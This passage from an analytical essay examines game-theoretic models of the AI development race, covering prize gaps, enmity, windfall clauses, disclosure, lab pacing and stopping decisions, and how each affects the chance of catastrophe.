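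Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, in which countries earn money from ordinary AI until one of them builds AGI. Caution is easier to maintain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and careful development pays better in the meantime. They acknowledge that the second country to build AGI might do better than the first by learning from its work, which would reverse the incentives. They cite evidence that the United States may be concentrating on building the best models and China on using them widely.

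### A winner-take-all prize does not always force a race

The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* accepts that the winner would take everything but rejects the common conclusion that each side therefore has to race whatever the other does. In its model, the first superintelligence can defeat or block any later one. The winner gains W and the loser loses W, unless the winner's AI escapes control, in which case both lose D. If neither side builds, nothing changes.

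Let q be the chance of losing control. A side that builds while its rival holds back can expect

(1 − q)W − qD.

This is negative if q is greater than W/(W + D). With W at 100 and D at 1,000, the threshold is about 9%. Above that threshold, a side does better to hold back if it is sure its rival will. If it expects its rival to build, it does better to build too, because holding back would leave it facing the same danger with no chance of winning. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, so each must trust the other not to leave to chase a rabbit.

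The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race. A side that is sure its rival will hold back chooses between building alone and having nobody build, and it doesn't lose the race in either case.

The example from Tan's model, with a 20% chance of disaster, is well above this threshold. Tan's countries rush because each compares deploying first with letting its rival deploy. If each could be confident that its rival would not deploy, waiting would be worth 0 and deploying first −130. So the two models disagree mainly about whether joint restraint is realistic, which depends on whether each side can check what the other is doing.

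Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion and describe the race as a trust dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that dangers which build up over time could create conditions for cooperation. But a government that sees only a 5% chance of losing control would still want to build alone unless it thought a disaster was at least 19 times as bad as winning was good. Two governments that accept the same reasoning can therefore still disagree about whether they are in a trust dilemma, if they differ on how likely or how bad a disaster would be.

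### What remains if one step fails

| Step that fails | What the prize would probably look like |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research only a little | Several unequal prizes, as in the market of 2026 |
| Rivals copy, steal or catch up | Two or more powers with similar AI |
| The leader can't achieve dominance in time | A temporary advantage, as with the atomic bomb |
| The leader loses control | A loss for everyone, including the "winner" |
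| Second place is worth a lot | One clear winner, but a smaller prize gap |

Loss of control means the rivals have been competing for something none of them would want, whereas the other failures leave them with a milder contest.

A very large speed-up in research would also make the second and third steps more likely, because rivals would have less time to catch up or respond. But it would leave less time to make the AI safe too, so the leader would have the most trouble keeping control of it under the same conditions that make a decisive advantage most plausible.

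On the evidence from 2026, a decisive advantage is possible but not the most likely result. The first step would be for automation to accelerate research as a whole, which it had not yet clearly done, and nobody has shown how a lead of a few months would overcome a nuclear deterrent. The doubt about research could disappear quickly if research does speed up, but the one about deterrence would probably take longer to resolve because it depends on weapons and factories as well as ideas.

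But governments and labs will act on the prize they expect, even if they are wrong about it. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is racing to build superintelligence, but they warn that it may feel forced to if Americans keep describing the contest as a race. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster and withstanding attacks that use AI, whatever course the technology takes, so its advice doesn't depend on knowing which of the five steps will fail.

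## How the gap between winner and loser affects safety

An AI lab that spends less time on testing can finish sooner, but its AI is more likely to go wrong. The risk a lab accepts depends partly on what it expects to happen if a rival finishes first, so a more valuable second place might make the leading labs more careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this choice in *Racing to the Precipice*, and several later models build on theirs.

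### A race in which caution costs speed

Each team in the model has a fixed capability, which reflects its talent, money and equipment, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and that team's safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster. A disaster is equally bad for every team.

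A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The enmity e ranges from 0, when a rival's safe win is as good as the team's own, to 1, when it is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.9 and team B 0.6, both teams know this, and enmity is 0.5. If A chose full safety, B could overtake it by choosing a safety level just under 0.7. Overtaking would be worth almost 0.7 to B, while letting A win would be worth only 0.5. B would therefore overtake, so A has to give up some safety to stay ahead.

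More generally, let A lead by Δ and choose a safety of s. B can win only if its own safety is below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth at most s − Δ to B. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. B stays behind if

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

A wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it sets its safety equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. In the example, A's lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, so its safety is 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If enmity were 0.25, A could choose full safety without losing.

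To find the average risk, suppose each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With two teams, narrow leads are more common than wide ones, and a lead of Δ has a probability density of 2(1 − Δ). The chance of disaster is 1 − Δ/e when the lead is smaller than e, and zero otherwise. The average is therefore

∫₀ᵉ 2(1 − Δ)(1 − Δ/e) dΔ = e − e²/3.

The table gives this risk for two teams and, from the general formula of Armstrong and colleagues, for three and five.

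| Enmity | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 53% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 23% | 32% | 45% |

With two teams, cutting enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk by 25 percentage points, and cutting it from 0.5 to 0 removes the remaining 42 points. The first part of any consolation prize therefore lowers the risk less than the last part.

The risk also depends on how much a team gains by skimping on safety. If capabilities range from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, teams tend to be further apart, and cutting safety is less likely to change who wins. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the risk falls from 67% to 42%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards technical approaches where taking risks brings little advantage.

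### What enmity measures

Enmity depends on the prize gap, but also on how bad a disaster would be. If a team values winning at W, losing safely at L and disaster at D, its enmity is

e = (W − L)/(W − D).

Suppose the prize is winner-take-all, with winning worth 100 and losing worth 0. If a disaster would also leave the team with nothing, D is 0 and enmity is 1. If the team instead values a disaster at −1,000, the prize gap is still 100, but enmity is only 0.09 and the two-team risk is about 9%.

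The 67% figure describes races between teams that would find a rival's safe victory as bad as a catastrophe, not winner-take-all races in general. A company that would only miss out on profits has little reason to see losing that way, unless it thinks mainly about its own survival. A government that expects the winner to dominate it might come closer to that view. If it valued losing at −500 and disaster at −1,000, its enmity would be 0.55, and a race between two such governments would carry a 45% risk.

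### When luck can decide the race

In the original model, the smallest lead in score guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead uses the logit form of the contest success function, with decisiveness written as m, so the team with the lower score sometimes wins.

Their equations have a simple solution when two teams know that they are equally capable. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by m/4 times that amount. Winning instead of losing is worth e·s, so the gain is m·e·s/4. The cost is the extra danger when the team wins, which happens half of the time. Setting m·e·s/4 equal to 1/2 gives

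s = 2/(m·e), up to a maximum of 1.

| Decisiveness m | Chance of winning with a score 0.1 higher | Risk, enmity 1 | Risk, enmity 0.5 | Risk, enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 62% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| 10 | 73% | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| No luck | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Halving enmity has the same effect as halving decisiveness, because the two are multiplied together. Likewise, halving the prize gap or decisiveness had the same effect on effort in the lottery contest. The bottom row is an exception. If luck plays no part and the teams are exactly level, even a tiny gap leads them to abandon all precautions. A better second prize therefore improves safety most when the race is uncertain.

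Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when teams differ in capability, more decisive races are more dangerous under most conditions. They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American and British governments knew much better what more money would achieve. Spending rose sharply, and the scientists later went ahead with the first test although some still feared it might ignite the atmosphere. The example fits the theory, but the United States had entered the war in the meantime, which also raised enmity.

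The original model also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. But a lab that finishes second may also have run dangerous experiments, so Emery-Xu and colleagues make overall safety depend on both teams. When the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, each team controls only half of the danger but still gives up as much to be careful. For two equal teams with a decisiveness of 5 and an enmity of 1, the risk of disaster rises from 60% to 80%.

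### When it helps to publish capabilities

Teams may not know their rivals' capabilities, or even their own. The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues for two teams with capabilities between 0 and 1, where luck plays no part in the outcome.

| Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
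| 0.25 | 0% | 47% | 23% |

The case in the first column is the safest because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result. That ignorance is hard to arrange in practice, since labs learn about their own abilities by doing research. Comparing the other two columns is more useful because a lab or government can choose whether to publish what it knows.

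When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk. With an enmity of 0.5, a team with a capability of 0.3 chooses a safety of 0.2, and one with a capability of 0.9 chooses 0.6. The danger is greatest when both teams are weak, because one of them still wins. Publishing capabilities helps if it reveals a wide gap, since the laggard then stops trying to catch up and the leader can take more care. But if it reveals that the teams are close, both cut their precautions.

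Which effect is stronger depends on decisiveness, m. In a case that Emery-Xu and colleagues work through, with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, publishing makes the race safer when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. At that level, a score 0.1 higher wins 65% of the time. The harm from publishing can be small, however. If luck plays no part, the earlier formulas give a risk of 49% in this case with or without publication.

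The missile race of the 1950s shows that secrecy can backfire by making a rival speed up. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds by 1959. The United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles, and it discovered that the Soviet Union had four. Openness can also speed up a race when the rivals are close. The public launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the Americans that they were only a little behind in space, and they launched their own satellite less than four months later.

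Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it. For AI, the model suggests that disclosure is safest early on, while nobody knows which research will work, and riskier between labs that are a few months apart and confident about what the next step requires.

### A second prize can also pay for more research

Making second place more attractive may lead to more AI development as well as gentler competition. In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), Naudé and Dimitri model teams that might not succeed at all. If a team invests x and its rival invests y, its chance of building AGI is

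a·x/(b + x + y),

where a is the highest chance the team could ever reach and b measures how hard the problem is. Each team tries to maximise its chance of success without losing money on average.

Suppose a is 0.5, b is 1, each unit of investment costs 0.2, and AGI is worth 1. A team without an active rival invests 1.5, which gives it a 30% chance of building AGI. Suppose a government also offers 0.5 for an advanced AI that falls short of AGI, and the team is equally likely to build either. The team can now afford to invest 2.75, and its chance of building AGI rises to 37%.

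The result depends on the kind of second prize. In this model, a team has to earn the second prize through research, and it is paid in addition to the main prize. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the loser benefits from a rival's safe victory without doing anything. A reward for intermediate results therefore encourages research, while a share of the winner's gains mainly makes losing easier to accept.

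Naudé and Dimitri also conclude that a second prize brings more competitors into the race, but in their model only the team with the best combination of ability and cost invests, with or without a second prize, unless several teams are tied. A second prize can still draw someone into a race that nobody would otherwise enter. The entry experiment by Cason and colleagues, in which sharing the prize attracted more people, is better evidence for their conclusion.

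Extra research could cancel out the benefit of gentler competition by making it more likely that someone builds the AI at all. The overall chance of disaster is the chance that someone succeeds multiplied by the chance that the resulting AI is unsafe. In a two-team race, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance that the AI is unsafe from 67% to 42%. To cancel that gain, the chance that someone succeeds would have to rise by 60%, for example from 50% to 80%. If it was already above about 63%, it could not rise enough, because it would have to exceed 100%.

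The other way the gap affects safety is through the number of teams. If enmity falls from 1 to 0.5 but the field grows from two teams to five, the risk stays at 67%. That calculation assumes that the newcomers are as capable, on average, as the original two. In the example with capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, a third team at 0.3 would not affect the leader, but one at 0.8 would reduce the leader's advantage from 0.3 to 0.1 and its safety from 0.6 to 0.2.

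The extra entrants in the experiment were mostly weaker than the others. This is reassuring if only the winner's AI is dangerous, but less so if a careless team that has fallen behind can also cause a disaster. Several wealthy labs are already committed to the race in frontier AI, so sharing the gains would probably do more good by easing competition than harm by attracting more entrants. The balance would be different for a dangerous technology that only one or two hesitant teams were pursuing.

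### An experiment on falling behind

Competitors who fall behind often take risks to catch up, and they may also take risks with safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them to race as two imaginary companies. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half.

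Unsafe development also earned more points immediately, with 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and the loser won nothing.

Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. For a player who always chose Unsafe, the chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

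| Highest possible chance of a setback | Players analysed | Unsafe choices from round two |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players facing a 90% maximum would be more careful than those facing 60%, and that a player's general attitude to risk would influence their choices. The data supported neither prediction. They added the 10% group later, and it contained a much larger share of South Africans than the other two. Its higher rate of Unsafe choices was not statistically significant after they adjusted for nationality and other characteristics.

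The finding about falling behind comes from an exploratory analysis of these 338 players. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by 34% in one version of the analysis and 27% in another. The first estimate was barely significant (p = 0.048) and the second was not (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe, leaders were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again than players who were behind.

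The rival's last move was a much better predictor. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe roughly doubled if the rival had just done so. This suggests that carelessness can spread from one competitor to another, although both players were also reacting to earlier events in the game.

The experiment gives little evidence on whether a smaller prize gap would help, because the winner's prize was 100 and the loser's was 0 in every group. Unsafe choices also paid more in each round whether or not they helped to win the race, and one player's setback never hurt the other. A closer test of the theory would vary the loser's share of the prize and make both players suffer if the winner had been careless.

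### Promising to give the prize away

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, in which AI companies promise in advance to donate a large part of any extraordinary profits to good causes. It was mainly meant to spread the benefits of AI, but it would also divide the prize, because rivals lose less by being beaten if the winner gives much of its money to causes that everyone values.

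Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add such a promise to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. The winner gives away a fraction τ of the prize and keeps the rest. Companies may not value a donation as much as money of their own, so the model includes a donation enmity, d. This is 0 if a donation is as good for a company as winning the same money, and 1 if it is as bad as disaster. When the race ends safely, the payoffs are

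winner: (1 − τ) + τ(1 − d) = 1 − τd

loser: (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d) = 1 − τd − (1 − τ)e.

The gap between them is (1 − τ)e. A company weighs this gap against what it would lose in a disaster, which is now 1 − τd instead of 1. Effective enmity is therefore

(1 − τ)e/(1 − τd).

If half of the prize is pledged, donation enmity is 0.25 and original enmity is 1, then effective enmity (e) is 0.5/0.875, or 0.57. The risk, e − e²/3, is then 46%, compared with 67% without the pledge. The table applies the same steps to other pledges.

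| Share of prize pledged | Donation enmity 0 | Donation enmity 0.25 | Donation enmity 0.5 | Donation enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 64% | 65% | 67% |
| 50% | 42% | 46% | 52% | 67% |
| 90% | 10% | 12% | 17% | 67% |

A small pledge hardly changes anything, and a large one also does little if the companies dislike where the money goes, as the last column shows. A medical research fund that all the companies admire would do more for safety than a foundation that promotes the winner's own views.

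The companies themselves can gain from the agreement. In the example where companies pledge half of the prize, each company's expected payoff doubles from 0.17 to 0.34, because a disaster is less likely to destroy the prize. Bova and colleagues find that the more dangerous the race is, the more willing companies should be to join.

A company may still want to join a promise to donate part of the prize after it learns that it is ahead. If enmity is 1 and the leader's advantage is 0.4, the leader chooses a safety of only 0.4. If both companies promised to give away two-thirds of the prize, and donation enmity were 0.25, the leader could choose full safety and its expected payoff would rise from 0.4 to 0.83. A leader already far enough ahead to be fully safe would gain nothing from the promise.

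Bova and colleagues suggest that the pledge should take effect only when every competitor has signed, so that companies cannot leave it to others. But a single refusal would then block it. By the same reasoning as before, a pledge by just one of two companies would still reduce the risk from 67% to 58%. The rival would have less to fear from losing, so the pledging company could be more careful whenever it was ahead. Its own expected payoff would rise from 0.17 to 0.22.

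### Would the winner pay?

These gains come during the race, but the winner pays after it. Bova and colleagues show that companies would rarely want to abandon the agreement as they learn who is ahead. But once a company has won safely, donating can't make its AI any safer, and in the example it would be better off keeping the whole prize, worth 1, than honouring the pledge and ending up with 0.875. O'Keefe and colleagues also worried that a company with such a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings against it.

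Doubts about payment weaken the pledge from the start. If the companies think the winner is only 50% likely to pay, a promise of half the prize has the same effect as a guaranteed quarter, and the risk is 59% instead of 46%.

Naudé and Dimitri propose taxing the company that builds AGI at a rate that rises with the danger its AI poses. Such a tax would not depend on the winner's goodwill. In the earlier example from their model, a team that expected to pay 60% or more would not invest. But a government might struggle to measure the danger, and it could not collect the tax after a catastrophe. If the racing teams belong to governments, there may be nobody to tax them.

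Sharing the prize reduces risk less when rivals want power as well as profit. Bova and colleagues assume that the winner can divide the prize like money. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that when a technology could suddenly shift the balance of power, it makes little sense to think of states as bargaining over shares of a prize. If profit makes up a fifth of what each side hopes to win, and the rest is power that the winner won't share, giving away half of the profit means giving away a tenth of the prize. That lowers the risk from 67% to 64%, and giving away all of the profit would lower it only to 61%. Joint control of the AI would address the remaining gap more directly, but the loser would need a way to ensure that the winner kept to the arrangement.

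OpenAI came closest to adopting a windfall clause. When it began taking money from investors in 2019, it capped the earliest investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in. Anything above that was to go to the non-profit that controlled the company. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the caps with ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

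OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told employees that May that the cap made sense when a single AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not when there were many good AGI companies. The second description fits the market in 2026 reasonably well. But a cap on extreme returns matters most if one company pulls far ahead, because it costs investors little when several companies share the market. By dropping the cap, OpenAI gave up most of its protection against a single company dominating, which was the outcome it had designed the cap for.

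The original cap was also a weak form of prize-sharing. It bound only one company, it allowed very large returns, and anything above the cap would have gone to OpenAI's own non-profit. Its removal shows that a company's need for capital can lead it to drop a pledge long before there is any windfall to share. Outside supervision had some effect, because the change could not go ahead until the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, were satisfied with its terms.

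Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which reduces what they personally gain from winning but doesn't bind other shareholders or rivals. The company also matches some of its employees' donations. No group of frontier labs appears to have signed a joint windfall clause.

Labs can share a prize through ownership instead of relying on a promise. If each of two labs owned a quarter of the other, the loser would automatically receive a quarter of the winner's profits. Enmity would fall from 1 to 0.67, and the risk from 67% to 52%. Google already owns part of Anthropic, so it would share in the profits if Anthropic won, but Anthropic has no similar claim on Google. Larger stakes in each other would probably worry competition regulators, because sharing profits gives labs less reason to compete on price, as well as less reason to race.

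## How the prize affects the speed of an AI race and the decision to stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause in AI development if every competitor paused too, and he said he thought so. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why rivals that would all like to slow down might keep going.

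In the race modelled by Armstrong and colleagues, labs choose how careful to be but can't choose to take longer, and one of them always finishes. In several models from 2026, labs can choose their pace. These models differ in their assumptions about the prize and in their conclusions about whether one lab's restraint would slow the others.

### The price of a month's delay

Gan models a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of N labs chooses what share of its computing power to spend on research and keeps that share fixed until it finishes. Another 5% always goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A lab that spends more on research finishes sooner but has less time to learn how to make its AI safe.

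Gan adds up the danger over the whole period as a cumulative hazard, H, so the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A catastrophe at any lab leaves every lab with nothing. If no catastrophe occurs, every lab is worth B, and one lab also wins a prize of Π. The chance of winning is a logit function of finishing dates, so each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ.

Suppose the labs are level and one of them considers finishing a month later. Let V be the amount by which cumulative hazard would fall if every lab took the extra month. Each lab creates an Nth of the hazard, so one lab's delay reduces it by V/N. The delay also has two costs for that lab:

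- It receives its money a month later, which costs it a fraction r of its value, where r is the monthly discount rate.
- Its chance of winning falls by about κ(N − 1)/N². As a fraction of the lab's expected value, B + Π/N, this costs it κ(N − 1)π/N, where π = Π/(Π + NB).

The lab accepts the delay if V/N is at least as large as the two costs combined. Multiplying everything by N gives

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

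The right-hand side is the threshold that a month's delay has to meet. In the first term, r is the loss from waiting. Gan's formula multiplies it by N because the delay makes all N labs safer, while the lab that delays counts only the benefit to itself. The second term arises because a lab that slows down loses some of its chance of winning to its N − 1 rivals. In this term, κ measures the contest's decisiveness, and π is the prize gap as a fraction of everything the labs stand to gain.

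If a rule delayed every lab by a month, all of them would be safer and nobody's chance of winning would change. The labs as a group should therefore accept a delay whenever V is at least r.

Gan sets N at 3, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, so the winner gets two-thirds of the total value and each loser gets a sixth. The hurdle for a racing lab is then 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. The hurdle for the group is 0.25% a month, so a racing lab would refuse many delays that would benefit the labs as a whole.

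### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

The table gives the main results of Gan's illustrative calibration.

| Case | Computing power spent on research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest twice as decisive | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Contest half as decisive | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| No reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
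| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The first row is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. Gan then chose the value of κ that would make them do so. The other rows follow from the model and these numbers.

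Labs can finish with such tiny research shares because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. After 69 months it has grown almost 3,000-fold, so 0.06% of it is more than three times the amount the racing labs used for research at the start.

The hurdle depends on κ multiplied by π, so halving the prize gap has the same effect as halving decisiveness. If the winner received half of the total value and each loser a quarter, the takeoff would again last about 29 months, with a 49% chance of catastrophe. Widening the gap has less effect, because the labs are already close to their maximum speed. If the winner received five-sixths, the labs would spend 95% of their computing power on research, and the risk of catastrophe would rise only from 75% to 81%.

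### How much of the danger comes from the contest

Removing the reward for speed cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the common rule's 6%. Labs also race because each one ignores the danger it creates for the others, so this doesn't show that the contest causes 91% of the extra danger.

Suppose a regulator first made each lab count that danger in full, perhaps through liability, without changing the contest. The hurdle would fall from 8.3% to 2.75%, and the risk would fall to 33%. Removing the contest after that would lower the risk to 6%, a drop of 27 percentage points, which is only 39% of the original gap.

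The two causes multiply each other, so whichever is removed first accounts for more of the gap. Each month saved is worth 2.75% to a lab, almost all of it from the contest. The lab also ignores two-thirds of the danger, which triples the hazard it will accept for that gain. Averaged over the two orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

The contest's share of the gap also depends on the assumed risk. When Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap if removed first and 20% if removed second, or 44% on average. If the risk is below about 12%, impatience and disregard for other labs would be enough to explain the race without a contest, since they would push research above half of all computing power.

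This is a serious limitation because a lab's behaviour depends on the risk it believes in. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5–10%, although those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff and so should be lower than the model's figure. If the labs believed the risk was 10%, their racing would not show that the prize was causing it.

### Publishing everything at once

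Labs in Gan's model can reach the slowest pace through a common rule. They would also reach it if they all published every research finding immediately, because they would then work from the same knowledge and finish at the same time.

If labs published their research, none could get ahead, so there would be no contest. Publication would also remove the other cause of racing. If one of three labs did more research, it would speed up all three and bear the danger from all three, so it would weigh the whole increase in hazard against its own gain from finishing sooner. The hurdle would fall to r, the same as under a common rule. Ending the contest but keeping research private would lower the hurdle only to Nr.

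Real releases fall far short of this ideal. Most open-weight models arrive months after the best closed ones, and releasing a finished model doesn't reveal all the research behind it. Even a short delay restores part of the contest. With Gan's value of κ, a lab that used secret findings to finish four months before two otherwise equal rivals would raise its chance of winning from 33% to 40%.

Publication could also help foreign rivals, which Gan does not consider, and people who want to misuse AI. A government could instead monitor how much computing power each lab uses for safety, but this would not remove the contest, because the labs' findings would stay private.

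### When one lab holds back

Each lab in Gan's model would break a voluntary promise to follow the common rule, because it would still benefit from speeding up again. If one lab kept the promise anyway and cut its research to 0.06% of its computing power, its two rivals would reduce theirs from 50% to 35%. The risk would fall to 57%, a drop about 27% as large as the common rule would achieve.

When one lab slows down, its rivals don't always do the same. They now have a better chance of winning, so they have more to lose from a catastrophe and more reason to be careful. But when there are several labs, each rival's chance of winning also becomes more sensitive to its own speed, which encourages it to go faster.

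Gan finds that rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2), and by speeding up if it is smaller. Here Π is the prize, B is what every lab keeps anyway, and N is the number of labs. With two labs, the rival always slows down. With three, the prize has to be more than three times B for the rivals to slow down, and with four, more than eight times. The baseline ratio is exactly three, so with three labs, a small step by one would leave the others' speed unchanged.

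In this model, dividing the prize more equally slows the race as a whole, but when there are three or more labs, it also makes rivals less likely to follow one lab's example.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the US president. According to Gan, each company promised to have controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

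Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because a lab gains as much as before from finishing early. It could still reduce the danger by making labs do more for safety. If every lab spent 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the risk in the racing case would fall from 75% to 54%. The risk would fall further if the labs did not respond by spending the remaining 75% on research.

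Making safety research more productive has a similar result. If each month of research achieved 25% more, the risk would fall to 63% if the labs kept to the same speed. But they would speed up, so the risk would fall only to 66%. In the cases Gan calculated, faster racing cancels between a quarter and a third of the benefit.

The model does not cover the audits themselves, so it can't show whether they would find dangerous faults. An auditor who could hold back an AI model would in effect set a speed limit, but the accord does not give auditors that power. The text says it may eventually make sense to make the accord's four commitments legally binding, but each lab would still be free to choose its own pace.

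### How far two firms go before they stop

Labs in Gan's model always finish unless there is a catastrophe. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms can stop for good at any time. Until then, both advance at the same speed, and the danger depends on how far the leader has gone. When both have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning money from the technology they have.

In the paper's main example, a firm earns a share of a prize that grows at rate β as its technology advances. A logit formula sets each firm's share, and γ measures decisiveness, meaning how much a lead raises that share. A lead of one unit gives a firm 73% of the prize at γ = 1 and 88% at γ = 2. The hazard of a disaster that ends both firms' income also grows as the technology advances, and equals λ0·e^(κt). Here κ is the growth rate of the hazard, whereas Gan's κ measures how much the contest rewards speed.

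When the firms are level, moving slightly ahead raises a firm's income at the rate β + γ/2. The β comes from the larger prize. The γ/2 comes from taking customers, and it is half of γ because the firm already has half of the market. Continuing is worthwhile as long as this rate exceeds the hazard. Setting the two equal gives a ceiling on how far the firms go:

(1/κ) log((β + γ/2)/λ0).

The formula applies when the initial hazard is below β + γ/2; otherwise, the ceiling is zero. Fudenberg and Koh also derive a floor, the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never started. The table uses β = 0.3, κ = 0.4 and λ0 = 0.2, and also shows the chance of disaster by the time the leader reaches each point.

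| γ | Floor | Ceiling | Risk at the floor | Risk at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always an even split) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 22% | 22% |
| 1 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 44% | 78% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 36% | 94% |

Dividing the prize evenly (γ = 0) doesn't stop development. Each firm gets half regardless of what it does, but better technology makes that half more valuable, so the firms advance to 1.0 and accept a 22% chance of disaster. A policy that only shared the prize would leave this incentive in place.

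If the firms could agree to stop together, they would do best to stop at 1.0 at every value of γ, because neither gains share when both advance. They go beyond 1.0 only because each tries to take customers from the other.

Neither firm goes past the ceiling because each can immediately see whether its rival has stopped. If one stops there, going on alone would add more danger than income for the other, so it stops too. The first firm knows this, so it has no reason to fear being left behind. Below the ceiling, a firm that stops may leave its rival advancing alone, although the rival will usually stop before the ceiling.

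Fudenberg and Koh also consider a technology that stays dangerous after development ends. Stopping then protects a firm only from further increases in the danger, so a high but steady risk gives it no reason to stop. With the numbers in the table, the ceiling would disappear at γ = 1 and γ = 2. For AI, this version seems at least as plausible as the main one, since a company that stopped training new models would probably keep selling its existing ones.

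### Noticing that a rival has stopped, and trusting it to

A lab may not learn for some time that its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh examine this delay in a separate example, where the technology is already so dangerous that both firms would like to stop at once. If the unit of time is a year, a firm's own progress raises its income at a rate of 50% a year, and its rival's progress lowers it at 25% a year. The discount rate is then 10% a year, and the chance of disaster in any year of racing is 63%.

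| What the firms do | Value to each firm, in years of current income |
|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10 |
| Both race until disaster | 1.2 |
| One stops and its rival never does | 0.7, for the firm that stops |

Both firms would be far better off if both stopped, but neither wants to stop alone if its rival would take too long to notice. In this example, they can end up racing until disaster if it takes more than 15 years on average to notice that a rival has stopped. With faster detection, they always stop eventually. But each would rather stop second, so they can still go past the ceiling, though by less as detection gets faster.

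Fifteen years is a very long time to overlook a rival's decision to stop, so slow detection alone does not convincingly explain an endless race when the danger is this high.

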